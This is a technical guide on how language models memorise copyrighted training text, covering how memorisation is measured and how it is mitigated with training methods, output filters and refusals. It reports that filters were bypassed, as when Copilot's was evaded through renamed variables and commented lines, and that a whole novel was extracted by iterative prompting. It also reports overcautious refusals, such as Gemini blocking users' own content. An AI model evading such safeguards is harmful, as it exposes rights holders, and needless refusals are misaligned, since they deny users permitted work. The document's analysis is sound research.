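β sets the strength of the correction. On the 6.9-billion-parameter model, this reduced the share of test sequences that the model reproduced from 89.3% to 7.0%. Its perplexity on other text rose from 19.5 to 29.2. Perplexity is roughly the number of next tokens that seem plausible to the model, so lower is better. An untouched model with 2.8 billion parameters scored 21.8, so the correction cost more than switching to a model less than half the size. A simpler method that switches off selected neurons left 30% of the sequences memorised but did not worsen perplexity at all.

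The correction also works less well on text that is repeated more often in training. In another model, it cut reproduction of personal records from 77% to 1% when training had included three copies of each record, but only from 100% to 84% when there were eight copies.

El Zein, Kumar and Henderson (2026), in *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs*, add a new layer just before the model chooses its next token. During training, the rest of the model stays frozen. The new layer adds noise to the activations and is penalised for the information it passes on, which should favour general meaning over exact wording. To see how much the bottleneck contributes, the researchers also trained an ordinary added layer on the same data. The table counts passages that Llama 3.1 8B had at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of reproducing verbatim.

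| Book | Original model | Ordinary added layer | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Animal Farm* | 1,506 | 502 | 106 |
| *The Fellowship of the Ring* | 1,454 | 556 | 48 |
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 1,264 | 698 | 163 |
| *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire* | 262 | 129 | 126 |
| *Crime and Punishment* | 1,432 | 1,219 | 957 |

For *Animal Farm*, the ordinary layer accounts for more than two-thirds of the reduction, and for *The Goblet of Fire*, nearly all of it. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from any disturbance to the model's final activations. Llama's MMLU score fell from 64.0% to 59.8% with the bottleneck and to 60.0% with the ordinary layer. The score of a second model, Qwen3 8B, barely fell. The bottleneck also made text generation 9% to 10% slower. El Zein and colleagues acknowledge that they reduced extraction without showing that the text had been removed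 from the parameters. Anyone who downloads the model could delete the layer.

### Choosing a method

| Method | When to apply it | What happens to the text | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduplication | Before training | The model sees fewer copies and memorises less | Misses altered copies and short quotations |
| Goldfish loss | During training | The model learns most tokens but not the unbroken passage | 2% to 50% more training text at the settings above; fails on famous works |
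| Differential privacy | During training | Each example has a limited effect on the model | Lower ability; almost no guarantee for a whole book |
| Surprise Masking | During pretraining or fine-tuning | The model does not practise predicting the masked tokens | Also masks useful text; untested on books |
| Training to decline | After pretraining | Stays in the parameters | New prompts or fine-tuning can bring it out |
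| Unlearning | After training | May leave the parameters, but this is hard to verify | Often damages other abilities |
| Correcting activations | While the model runs | Stays in the parameters | Perplexity up by half in the largest test |
| Information bottleneck | After training, as an added layer | Stays in the parameters | Slower output and sometimes lower scores |

The developer of an open-weight model should rely on methods that work before or during training. Deduplication and the goldfish loss work well together because deduplication leaves fewer altered copies of a passage, in which the loss might mask different tokens. Hans and colleagues suggest applying the goldfish loss selectively, to high-risk sources or late stages of training. Given the Hubble results on timing, a developer could mask 2% of tokens in ordinary web text and perhaps a quarter in books and news articles during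 annealing. Nobody has tested that combination on a large model.

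## Measuring how much text a model has memorised

A developer who has deduplicated a corpus or used the goldfish loss still has to check how much text the finished model memorised. In the usual test, called discoverable extraction, the developer splits a passage from the training data into a prefix and a suffix, typically of 50 tokens each, and gives the model the prefix. The passage counts as extracted if the model reproduces the suffix exactly.

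Researchers generally accept a match of 50 tokens, or about 37 words, as long enough to rule out coincidence, though some have used 32 tokens. The test works best before chat training, when a model continues whatever text it is given. A chatbot may comment on the passage instead, so researchers need other methods to extract text from commercial products.

### What a single attempt misses

The test normally uses greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. The result is the same every time, but one wrong token can hide a memorised passage. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Pythia 12B, an open-weight model. The model's first choice matched the original for 36 tokens, but the next correct token was only its second choice. Greedy decoding took the first choice, and the rest of the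 output diverged from the original. If it had taken the second, every remaining first choice would have been correct. With ordinary random sampling, the model would produce the whole suffix 16.2% of the time.

Probabilistic extraction measures this probability directly. For a prefix *c* and a suffix of T tokens, the generation probability is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens:

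p = P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × P(x_T | c, x₁, …, x_{T−1})

Software can calculate the probability that a model will reproduce a passage verbatim by running the passage through the model once and multiplying the probabilities the model gives to each correct token. The model does not need to generate any text. The product shrinks quickly as the passage gets longer. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 90% has only a 0.5% chance of producing 50 correct tokens in a row. For a 0.1% chance, it must average about 87% per token.

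If a user tries n times with the same prompt, the chance of seeing the passage at least once is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model reproduces a passage in 1% of attempts on average (p = 0.01), the chance of seeing it at least once in 100 attempts (n = 100) is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The other 37% of the time, the passage would not appear at all. A user would need 299 attempts to be 95% sure of seeing it.

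Hayes and colleagues do not recommend a limit for n or p, because the acceptable risk depends on the text. Someone looking for a credit card number can check each guess elsewhere, so one success in a thousand attempts may be enough. But someone who wants to read a novel cannot tell which of a thousand answers is the real text. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains that the formula also works for diffusion language models, which fill in tokens over a series of steps.

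### Near-verbatim extraction

Exact matching is too strict a test for copyright purposes, because a novel with a few altered commas is still recognisably the same novel. It can also make training methods meant to reduce memorisation look more effective than they are. If a method makes a model get one token in 50 wrong but the rest right, the exact-match score falls to zero even though the model still reproduces almost all of the text.

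*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) measures closeness by Levenshtein distance, the fewest tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. It allows up to five such edits in 50 tokens. The near-verbatim probability is the total probability of all continuations within that limit.

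Nobody can add these up one by one. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than a trillion ways to replace just two tokens in a 50-token passage. Random sampling is also expensive, since a reliable estimate for one passage near the 0.1% level takes about 100,000 samples. Their decoding-constrained beam search examines only the most promising continuations:

1. The software extends the prefix by each of the 40 likeliest next tokens and records the probabilities.
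2. It keeps the 20 most probable partial continuations and drops the others.
3. It extends each of those by its own 40 likeliest tokens, keeps the best 20 again, and repeats this up to the last token. There it keeps all the candidates, up to 800.
4. It discards candidates more than five edits away from the true suffix and adds up the probabilities of the rest.

The total is a lower bound, because some of the dropped continuations might have counted. The search takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples. It works well for memorised text because any token that is not the model's first choice has a probability of at most one-half. Ten such tokens would push a continuation's probability below 0.1%, so any continuation above that level must follow the model's first choice in at least 41 of 50 places and will usually stay among the best 20.

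For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B had a 14% chance of producing the exact text and at least a 72% chance of producing something within five edits of it. The table shows the share of 10,000 Wikipedia passages that were extractable from OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data.

| | Exact match | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

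The standard test found fewer than a quarter of the passages that the most sensitive test found. All four rates stayed near zero on Wikipedia text written after the model's training. The standard test also misses more in larger models. Allowing five edits added 76 extractable passages from *The Great Gatsby* for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 1,606 for the 70-billion-parameter version. Most of those 1,606 had no chance of appearing word for word under the sampling settings used. A typical difference was a space after a dash.

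### Predictable text and memorised text

A model can also produce text that was not in its training data, most obviously when a user asks it to repeat a sentence. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, tested this with the chat version of OLMo 2 32B. It correctly repeated 70.1% of passages from its training data and 70.6% of passages written later. Someone who tested only the training passages might have mistaken the 70.1% for memorisation.

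A serious method can have the same flaw as that test. One existing method searches for a short, often nonsensical prompt that makes a model produce a famous quotation, and counts the quotation as memorised if the prompt is shorter than the quotation. With a looser success condition, the method found a prompt that made Llama 2 13B produce the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line about missing every shot you don't take. It also found one that made the model produce a remark by the basketball player Jalen Brunson from the 2026 NBA Finals, years after the model was trained.

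Researchers have proposed a matched comparison, which runs the same procedure on training text and on control text that the model cannot have memorised. The control text should resemble the training text in source, format and length. For OLMo 2 32B, whose training data ends in December 2023, they took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated from 2021 to that cutoff, and 5,000 control passages from entries dated 2024.

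With greedy decoding and 10-token suffixes, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the control passages. About 24% of the apparent extractions were therefore false positives, meaning matches that the model could have produced through ordinary prediction, though the comparison can't be used to identify which ones. With 50-token suffixes, the rates were 0.74% for training passages and 0.04% for controls. The control rate is too high because it came from a single passage that turned out to contain older text.

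### The conformal test

The conformal test turns this comparison into a decision about a single passage. The researcher scores the passage and N control passages in the same way, for example by generation probability, and calculates:

p-value = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the passage) / (N + 1)

If the passage were unseen text like the controls, it would be equally likely to have any rank among the N + 1 scores, so it would get a p-value of 0.1% or less at most 0.1% of the time. With 5,000 controls, the decision threshold is the fifth-highest control score. At most four controls score as high as a passage above that threshold, so its p-value is at most 5/5,001, just under 0.1%.

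This threshold was a probability of 0.95 for 10-token suffixes, because short phrases are often easy to predict without memorisation, and about 0.000009 for 50-token suffixes. After subtracting the expected false positives, the researchers could claim memorisation for 1.06% of training passages with 10-token suffixes and 2.64% with 50-token suffixes. Models reproduce long passages less often, but a long passage can be good evidence of memorisation even when its probability is low.

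The guarantee covers one passage at a time, so a developer who tests 5,000 passages that the model never saw should expect up to five false claims at the 0.1% level. The guarantee also depends on good controls. If the control text is harder to predict than the text under test, the threshold will be too low and the test will overstate memorisation. If the controls contain old text, the test will understate it. The researchers found 12 such passages among their 5,000 controls, and removing them raised the measured rate at the strictest setting from 0.44% to 3.06%.

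### Two disputed claims

In September 2026, Cooper, the lead author of these methods, used the same reasoning to criticise *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which found that fine-tuning on one novelist's books revived recall of others. The study reported that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) objects that this figure counts any run of five matching words, pooled over 100 attempts at every excerpt. The prompts were also detailed summaries of the excerpts, and a model told that Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh at night may write a matching sentence without having memorised it. The study excluded five-word runs that appeared in the prompt, but this does not catch words that the model has rearranged.

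The study did not run its procedure on books published after the models' training, which would have shown how many matches arise this way. It did test GPT-4o after fine-tuning on synthetic stories, and the model still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*. The study called that experiment's results "near-zero extraction", but Cooper points out that the same score in the main experiment would have meant the model had memorised a fifth of the novel.

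Cooper co-authored competing measures and so has a stake in the argument, but the missing control is a real gap. The objection does not apply to the study's longest matches, one of which ran to about 460 words, far too long for a model to assemble from a summary. The evidence supports the finding that fine-tuning can restore a model's recall of long passages, but not the claim that it recovers most of a book.

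Other researchers have argued that extraction is poor evidence of memorisation, because models can complete passages whose exact text was not in their training data. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* replies that near-copies count as training data, and that these researchers did not remove them. Counting near-copies is sensible for a copyright owner, to whom it makes little difference which edition the model learned from.

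### How much memorisation varies between books

A single memorisation rate for a whole corpus is a poor guide to how much of any one work a model has memorised. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models for memorisation of 200 books from the pirated Books3 collection. They chose 100 of the books at random and the other 100 to include popular books, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta.

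The study took 100-token passages from each book, starting a new one every ten characters until the end. *The Great Gatsby* yields about 27,000 overlapping passages. The first half of each passage was the prompt, and the second half counted as extracted if the model had at least a 0.1% probability of generating it. Coverage is the share of the book's characters that fall in at least one extracted second half.

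Most models had memorised very little of most books, but Llama 3.1 70B had 96.3% coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and had memorised nearly all of *1984*. Its average across random passages from Books3 was about 0.6%, so neither case could have been detected from the average alone. The next table uses a stricter limit of 1% and compares *Harry Potter* with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta. All three models had trained on both books.

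| | *Harry Potter* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Models of similar size from different companies also memorised different amounts. Coverage of *The Alchemist* was 49.1% for Llama 3.1 70B, 5.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% for DeepSeek V1 67B. The developers of Qwen and DeepSeek have not disclosed whether these models trained on Books3, so part of the gap may come from the data. The Llama models all trained on Books3, so its presence or absence cannot explain the differences among them. Larger Llama models generally memorised more than smaller ones, and newer versions usually memorised more than older ones of about the same size.

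Some extracted passages probably came from sources other than the books themselves. The seven largest models had all memorised the same two parts of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, which contain lines that many websites quote. Phi 4, which Microsoft did not train on whole copyrighted books, reproduced only famous quotations that appear in a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates, including verses from the King James Bible.

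High coverage means that someone who already has the book can extract it in pieces. To test whether Llama 3.1 70B could produce *Harry Potter* continuously, the researchers gave it only "Mr. and Mrs. D" and used beam search to generate 50 tokens at a time, feeding each result back in as the next prompt. When generation would have stopped at the end of a chapter, their software inserted the next chapter heading. The output was a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1, and most of the differences were in formatting. The researchers describe this as an extreme case, unlike most of the other books they tested.

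### Memorised passages that never appear

The 0.1% limit was deliberately cautious. To find out how much lower it could go, *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* compared four books in Llama 3.1 70B's training data with later books by the same authors. The researchers removed quotations of older text from each later book, such as lines from Poe's "The Raven" in *Sunrise on the Reaping*. They then used the highest probability of any remaining passage, rounded up to a power of ten, as the threshold for the earlier book.

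| Book in the training data | Later book used as a control | Threshold | Share memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | Almost none |

These thresholds are so small because each is the product of 50 token probabilities. A probability of 10⁻²¹ means that the model gave the correct tokens a geometric average probability of about 38%. It never did that well on any 50 consecutive tokens of Dan Brown's *The Secret of Secrets*, so doing better on Brown's *The Da Vinci Code* is evidence that the model retained something of that text from training.

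Each threshold comes from the highest score in one control book, and another control might have scored higher, so the thresholds have no certified error rate, unlike those from the conformal test. But the results do not depend on borderline passages. Raising every threshold 100,000-fold still leaves 55.6% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 46.4% of *The Hunger Games* and 28.4% of *We Were Eight Years in Power* above the threshold.

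A passage just above such a threshold counts as memorised, but users will almost certainly never see it through ordinary sampling. If the model has a 10⁻²¹ probability of producing the passage on each attempt, it would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95% chance of producing it at least once. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take almost seven times the age of the universe.

The researchers therefore propose a stricter definition of extractable memorisation, with two conditions:

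- The passage scores above the threshold set by matched control text.
- A fixed procedure generates it within a realistic number of attempts, with a stated probability of success.

With 100,000 attempts and a 95% chance of success, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* is both memorised and extractable word for word. Another 56% of the book is memorised but can't be extracted within those limits.

However, whether a passage is out of reach depends on the extraction method. Beam search recovered 10.4% of the book exactly, using about as much compute as 20 samples per passage, including 1.8% of the book that random sampling would not have produced in 100,000 attempts. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can use beam search, so its developer should test with both beam search and random sampling.

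Longer prompts can also extract more memorised text. In the 2025 study, the share of *Beloved* that could be extracted from Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts.

### What a sound claim must state

"Llama 3.1 70B has memorised *Harry Potter*" is too vague for anyone to check. A sound version of the claim would give:

- **The model:** Llama 3.1 70B, before chat training.
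- **The prompt:** the 50 tokens of the book that come just before each passage.
- **The decoding method:** random sampling from the 40 likeliest tokens, counting passages with a probability of at least 0.1%.
- **The length:** 50 tokens.
- **The tolerance:** none, so every token must match.
- **The control text:** books published in 2025, after the model's training, from which the same procedure extracted only boilerplate and well-known quotations.

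By this measure, the model has memorised 96.3% of the book. To support a claim about what users are likely to see, researchers also need to specify the number of attempts and, for a chatbot, test the finished product with its chat training and output filters in place.

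## Blocking, flagging and attributing outputs that match protected text

A company that runs its model as a service can use an output filter to compare each answer with a list of protected works before the user reads it. The filter leaves memorised text in the model, but the company can add a work to the list without retraining. The filter is also useful for text that has been removed from the training data. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) found that a model may still complete a removed passage word for word. The list should therefore include works that the company deleted from its training data as well as those it kept.

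### How a filter checks an answer

A typical filter works in five steps:

1. The developer collects the protected works and cuts each one into overlapping n-grams. With n = 10, the first covers tokens 1 to 10, the second covers tokens 2 to 11, and so on. These n-grams form the index.
2. Software normalises both the works and the answer, for example by converting them to lower case and removing extra spaces, so that trivial differences do not hide a match.
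3. Each time the model adds a token, the software looks up the n-gram that ends with it.
4. The software joins neighbouring matches into a longer one. In *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (2025), n-grams are 25 characters long, and k matches in a row make a quotation of 25 + k − 1 characters. Seventy-six matches in a row therefore mean 100 copied characters.
5. If the match is longer than a set threshold, the software blocks the answer, shortens the quotation, has the model rewrite it, adds a citation or warns the user.

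Most chatbots show an answer while the model is still writing it. If a filter's threshold is a 40-word match, it confirms the match only at the fortieth word, when the first 39 are already on the screen and the user may have read them. The software can prevent this by holding back the most recent 40 words, which causes a short delay.

The company also has to decide what happens when the filter fails. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, which covers OpenAI's models on the Azure cloud service, the service still sends an answer if the filter is down or too slow. The response then contains an error message, and a company that relies on the filter has to write software that checks for it.

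### Bloom filters and false matches

An index of a large corpus may hold a trillion n-grams, too many to store as ordinary text in a fast memory. Many filters therefore use a Bloom filter, which records only whether an item is on a list. It starts as a long row of bits, all set to 0. To add an n-gram, the software runs it through several hash functions, each of which gives a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To check an n-gram from an answer, the software calculates its positions in the same way. If any of those bits is 0, the n-gram is not on the list. If all of them are 1, it probably is, but other n-grams may have set the same bits by coincidence. A Bloom filter therefore never misses an n-gram on its list but sometimes reports a false match. (*Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) describes using one to find duplicates in training data.)

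For N n-grams and a false-positive rate f, the filter needs this many bits:

bits = −N ln f / (ln 2)²

At a rate of 1%, this is about 9.6 bits per n-gram, or 1.2 terabytes for a trillion. That rate sounds low, but a 300-token answer contains 291 overlapping ten-token windows, and each one is a chance for a false match:

1 − 0.99^291 ≈ 0.95

The filter would report a match in about 95% of answers that copied nothing. A larger filter reduces the problem:

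| False-positive rate per n-gram | Size for one trillion n-grams | Chance of a false match in a 300-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.2 terabytes | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.4 terabytes | 2.9% |
| 1 in a million | 3.6 terabytes | 0.03% |

A developer can reduce false alarms without using a larger filter. If the software acts only on three matches in a row, the smallest filter in the table gives a false alarm in about 0.03% of answers (289 × 0.01³), the same as the largest. It then misses copied runs of 10 or 11 tokens, but these rarely matter. The software can also check every match against an index of the works' full text. With the smallest filter, an answer that copies nothing would need about three checks. The developer needs this index anyway to cite a source, because a Bloom filter does not record which work an n-gram came from.

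### MemFree decoding

A filter can also intervene before the model finishes a copied phrase. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) introduced MemFree decoding, which checks whether each new token would complete an n-gram on the list of protected n-grams. If it would, the software sets that token's probability to zero and the model picks another. This avoids generating the whole answer again, but it requires control over the model's token probabilities, so a company that only buys access to finished answers cannot use it.

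The researchers built MemFree's index from the Pile, an 800-gigabyte corpus. A Bloom filter of every ten-token sequence took 40.5 gigabytes. Limiting the filter to repeated sequences, which models are most likely to memorise, reduced it to 1.6 gigabytes. One processor core could perform 10,000 lookups in about 50 milliseconds. A model with 6 billion parameters reproduced more than 12,000 test passages verbatim without MemFree and four with it. Those four were too rare in the corpus to be in the index. The filter's 1% false-positive rate was tolerable because a false match changes only one token of the answer.

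But many of the passages that no longer matched exactly were still recognisable copies. After the filter rejected a token, some models misspelled a word, changed the punctuation or replaced "and" with "&", then continued the original text. Changing every tenth token of a 50-token passage is enough to stop all 41 of its ten-token windows from matching the index. That takes only five edits, so the passage would still count as extracted under the near-verbatim measure that Cooper, Lemley and colleagues used.

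Ippolito and colleagues also got past the filter in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. In 2022, the filter blocked a famous function from the video game *Quake* when they typed the function's opening lines. When they gave the variables French names, Copilot completed the function, also using French names. It also produced the whole function when they started each line with a comment symbol. Normalisation could remove the comment symbols but not undo the translation.

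Vijayavallabh (2026), in *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?*, later got better results by applying a ten-token blocklist to a model that had memorised passages from novels. The share of the original words that appeared in near-verbatim runs of at least 20 words fell from 42% to 2%. None of 100 passages remained even moderately similar to the original, compared with 52 without the filter, although Vijayavallabh had expected looser copies to get through. The blocklist did not intervene on any of 850 ordinary prompts. This is good evidence that a filter can stop a model from continuing a listed book, but the restyled prompts that defeated Copilot's filter are a harder test. A blocklist also does not protect works that are not on it. Some decoding methods, including *Anchored Decoding*, offer a mathematical limit on copying without such a list.

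### What commercial filters cover

GitHub, Microsoft and Google all check for copied text, but their documentation gives very different amounts of detail.

| Product | Length that counts as a match | What it compares the output with | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | About 150 characters | Public code on GitHub | Block, or show the source and licence |
| Microsoft, code | Not stated | GitHub code up to 6 April 2023 | Block, or report a source and licence |
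| Microsoft, text | Over 200 characters of news or web text; over 11 words of lyrics; 40 characters of a recipe's creative text | Known news, lyrics and recipes, and pages on webmd.com | Block or report |
| Google's Gemini | Quotation "at length" | Not stated in full | Stop the answer or cite a source |

GitHub compares Copilot's suggestions and the code around them with an index of all public repositories on its site. It refreshes the index every few months, so the search can miss new code, and it does not cover private repositories or code on other sites. Typically, fewer than 1% of suggestions match. Users can block matching suggestions or allow them with a reference. For code that appears as the user types, Copilot logs a reference only if the user accepts the suggestion, and it does not check suggestions that the user has altered. GitHub says the log gives the address of each matching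 file and its licence, if any.

Copilot's coding agent, which carries out whole programming tasks unattended, does not support blocking, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026). Even if a customer has set the policy to "Block", the agent writes the matching code and highlights it in the session log. Someone then has to read the log before the code goes into a product, which is easy to forget because the agent is meant to work without supervision.

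Microsoft gives the most detailed thresholds. Its text detector is meant to catch long passages that are "substantially similar" to a news article as well as exact copies, but the documentation does not explain how it measures similarity. The coverage is narrower than the name "protected material detection" suggests. The web category contains only one site, the health publisher WebMD, and none of the four text categories is for books, though one suggested use mentions book excerpts. A company that wants to stop its chatbot from reciting novels should test the detector on novels before relying on it. The code index is also more than three years out of date.

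According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, both of the company's detectors are on by default, but customers can switch them off or use them in annotate mode, which reports a match without blocking it.

Google promises that its cloud products cite a web page or code source when they "directly quote at length", but it does not say how long a quotation must be. In Gemini Code Assist, its programming assistant, users can block code that matches a cited source. When developers use Gemini through Google's programming interface, an answer may instead end early with the code "RECITATION". According to Google's documentation, as quoted on its developer forum, this code means that the content "potentially contains copyright violations". A citation does not prove where the model learned the text. Google's *Generative Code Assistance* notes that the same content may appear on several pages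 and that Google tries to cite a popular one. That page may be a copy with the wrong licence.

### Indemnities

Microsoft promises to defend customers against certain copyright claims over its models' output, but only if they use the safeguards. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* sets these conditions for customers who build products on the Azure OpenAI service:

- The product's system prompt must tell the model not to infringe copyright.
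- The customer must test the product for copied third-party content, deal with any significant copying and keep the report.
- For open-ended writing, the text detector must block matches. For code, it is enough to report them if the customer complies with the cited licence.
- For either use, a separate filter must block prompts designed to get around the model's rules.

Some customers use an asynchronous filter, which shows text immediately and flags matches afterwards. Microsoft's promise does not cover the flagged text, and it covers flagged code only if the customer complies with the code's licence. Customers who choose this filter for its speed can therefore bear the legal risk for the output it flags.

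To be indemnified when using GitHub's products, customers must either set the filter to "Block" or comply with the licences it cites. Because the coding agent does not block matches, a cautious customer would check the agent's logs and follow the licences even with "Block" on. Google also indemnifies customers of some Gemini products. An indemnity moves the cost of a lawsuit to a company that can better afford it, but does not make the filter more accurate.

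### Tracing an answer to training text

Commercial filters usually compare answers with a list of protected works or public code. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, instead compares answers from the institute's OLMo models with their training data. It uses a version of the suffix arrays used for deduplication. The software finds stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the training data, keeps those that are long and made of unusual words, and shows the documents that contain them. The search covers trillions of tokens and takes seconds.

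Searching the training data for text that matches an output helps a developer investigate complaints. If a novelist finds a familiar paragraph in an answer, the developer can look up whether the paragraph was in the training data, how many copies there were and which websites they came from. The developer can then remove those copies from the next training corpus and add the novel to the output filter.

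A match shows only that the same words appear in the output and the training data. The model may have learned them from another copy or put together a common sentence itself. OLMoTrace cannot find a source whose ideas the model has paraphrased. The attribution method in *Bergson* estimates which training text influenced a result, but requires far more computation. Outsiders can use a tool like OLMoTrace only if the developer lets them search its training data, and most leading companies do not. A company could still run such a tool privately and give rights holders the results for their own works.

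### Refusal training and system prompts

A filter acts only after the model has started to copy something. Refusal training can prevent the copying from starting, and so can a request in the system prompt, the instructions that a company places before a user's conversation. A system prompt takes minutes to change and costs little to run. Refusal training takes longer but should be more reliable when a user's instructions conflict with the company's.

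Both have advantages over a list. A model that recognises a request for the first chapter of *Harry Potter* can decline it in any language and offer a summary. It can do the same for a novel that no publisher has listed. The user also gets an explanation instead of an answer that stops mid-sentence.

A model trained not to reproduce protected text often lacks the information to tell which works are protected. If it is trained to be cautious, it may refuse to recite a poem from 1820 or to correct a poem that the user wrote. It may also reproduce a protected passage without identifying it, especially when the user pastes in an opening line and asks for more. An output filter would catch that passage if it was on the filter's list, however the user had asked for it.

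A company should use refusals to handle plain requests for protected text and an output filter to catch what the refusals miss. Microsoft's indemnity terms require this kind of combination for writing tools. A company that combines them then needs to test the whole product, because users may still find prompts that get past both.

### Matches that a filter should allow

Many matches are lawful or harmless, and a filter that blocks all of them will annoy users without protecting any author.

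Copyright law generally allows a critic to quote a few lines of a novel to discuss them. The filter compares words and has no information about why the user wants them. The practical answer is to allow short quotations that name the author and title, and to limit the total quoted from each work.

A filter can wrongly block public-domain text that protected books quote. If a developer indexes a book that contains verses from the King James Bible, the filter will block those verses in any output. The developer should therefore remove from the index any n-grams that also occur in known public-domain works. Some works, such as *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, are in the public domain in some countries but not others, so the filter's rules for them need to vary by country.

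Stock phrases are harder to remove. Ippolito and colleagues found that 88.6% of a set of reference summaries of US bills contained at least one ten-token match with their index. Some matches were Bloom filter errors, and others were names such as "Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act of 1974", which MemFree would have forced the model to get wrong. The problem was worse in Russian because the model's tokeniser split Russian words into many small pieces, so ten tokens might cover only two or three words. In one Russian dataset, 43% of ten-token sequences matched. A filter for several languages should count words or characters instead of tokens.

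Code has stock phrases too. GitHub's documentation suggests testing its reference feature with FizzBuzz, a beginner's exercise that thousands of people have solved in nearly the same way. Deleting every n-gram that appears in many documents would also delete the famous novels that models memorise best. The length of a match is a better way to tell stock phrases from copied text, because a match on the name of a law ends with the name, while a copied novel goes on for paragraphs.

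Licence notices should always pass, because a filter that removed one could turn permitted copying into a breach of the licence.

Users often supply the matching text themselves. In *FinishReason::RECITATION issue wtih my own content via API*, a post on Google's developer forum, Halas complained that Gemini refused to translate or modify Halas's own website. All the sources Gemini cited were pages from that site. A reply said that there was no way to bypass the check and suggested a higher temperature, which is poor advice for a translation because it makes the model's choice of words more random. Other developers reported the same error when they asked Gemini to tidy up code they had supplied (for example, in *No response due to RECITATION finishReason*) or to search their own files (*Persistant issue with recitation Gemini API file search*). In *AI license log*, a programmer objected that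 a Google coding tool attributed code from the programmer's own project to other people. These are individual complaints, some about old models, and they do not show how common the errors are.

The software can avoid most of these errors by ignoring n-grams that already appear in the user's prompt. This does not create much of a loophole, because if someone pastes in half a chapter and asks for the rest, the filter will still catch the second half, which is not in the prompt.

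A company that connects a chatbot to its own manuals can exempt text retrieved from them from the output filter. But if the chatbot finds a newspaper article through a web search, an exemption would let it display the whole article and leave the reader no reason to visit the newspaper's site. The usual limit on quotations should apply to such articles, with a link to the source.

Trade secrets do not belong in a shared index. A Bloom filter contains no readable text, but anyone who can query it can test guesses. If a drug company indexed the sentence "we will charge $400 a dose from March", a competitor could try every plausible price and see which one matches. A company with such secrets should keep a private index inside its own systems and limit who can query it. Even a private index would miss a paraphrase, so it is safer to keep the secret out of the model and restrict who can retrieve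 it.

### Setting a threshold and handling complaints

The published thresholds are closer in length than they appear, because they use different units. English text has about six characters per word, counting the space, so Microsoft's 200 characters are about 33 words and GitHub's 150 would be about 25. Both are a little shorter than the passage used in the usual 50-token test for memorisation. No threshold guarantees that text below it is lawful. In *Infopaq* (2009), the EU's highest court ruled that an 11-word extract could be protected if it expressed the author's own creativity.

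A developer can choose a match-length threshold by measuring how often the filter flags ordinary answers and how often it misses protected text. First, it should run the filter on several thousand ordinary answers at different thresholds and have people check the matches. Then it should prompt the model with the openings of listed works, including restyled versions, and see how much protected text gets through. If a threshold of 15 words interrupts one ordinary answer in 50 and a threshold of 30 interrupts one in 5,000, the longer one is probably better for prose, provided that the model rarely copies 15 words or more and then stops before 30. Lyrics and short poems need a lower threshold because 30 words may be a large part of the work.

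A filter can respond more strictly to longer matches. A chatbot might quote up to 30 words with a source, and shorten or summarise anything longer. For code, it makes more sense to show the licence first and block only matches whose licence is incompatible with the user's project.

The developer should limit the total amount of each work that one account can receive, as well as the amount in each answer. With only a limit of 33 words per answer, a user could collect a 90,000-word novel in about 2,700 answers, which a simple program could request overnight. Enforcing the total limit requires a record of what people have read, so the developer should store only the work's identifier and the positions of the matching passages, and delete the record after a fixed time.

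Rights holders will complain about works that the filter missed. Microsoft lets owners of text ask it to protect their material. The developer should check ownership as carefully as it would for a corpus removal request, because a false claim could block somebody else's writing for every user. It should then index the main editions, test the prompt from the complaint and variations of it, and tell the claimant what changed.

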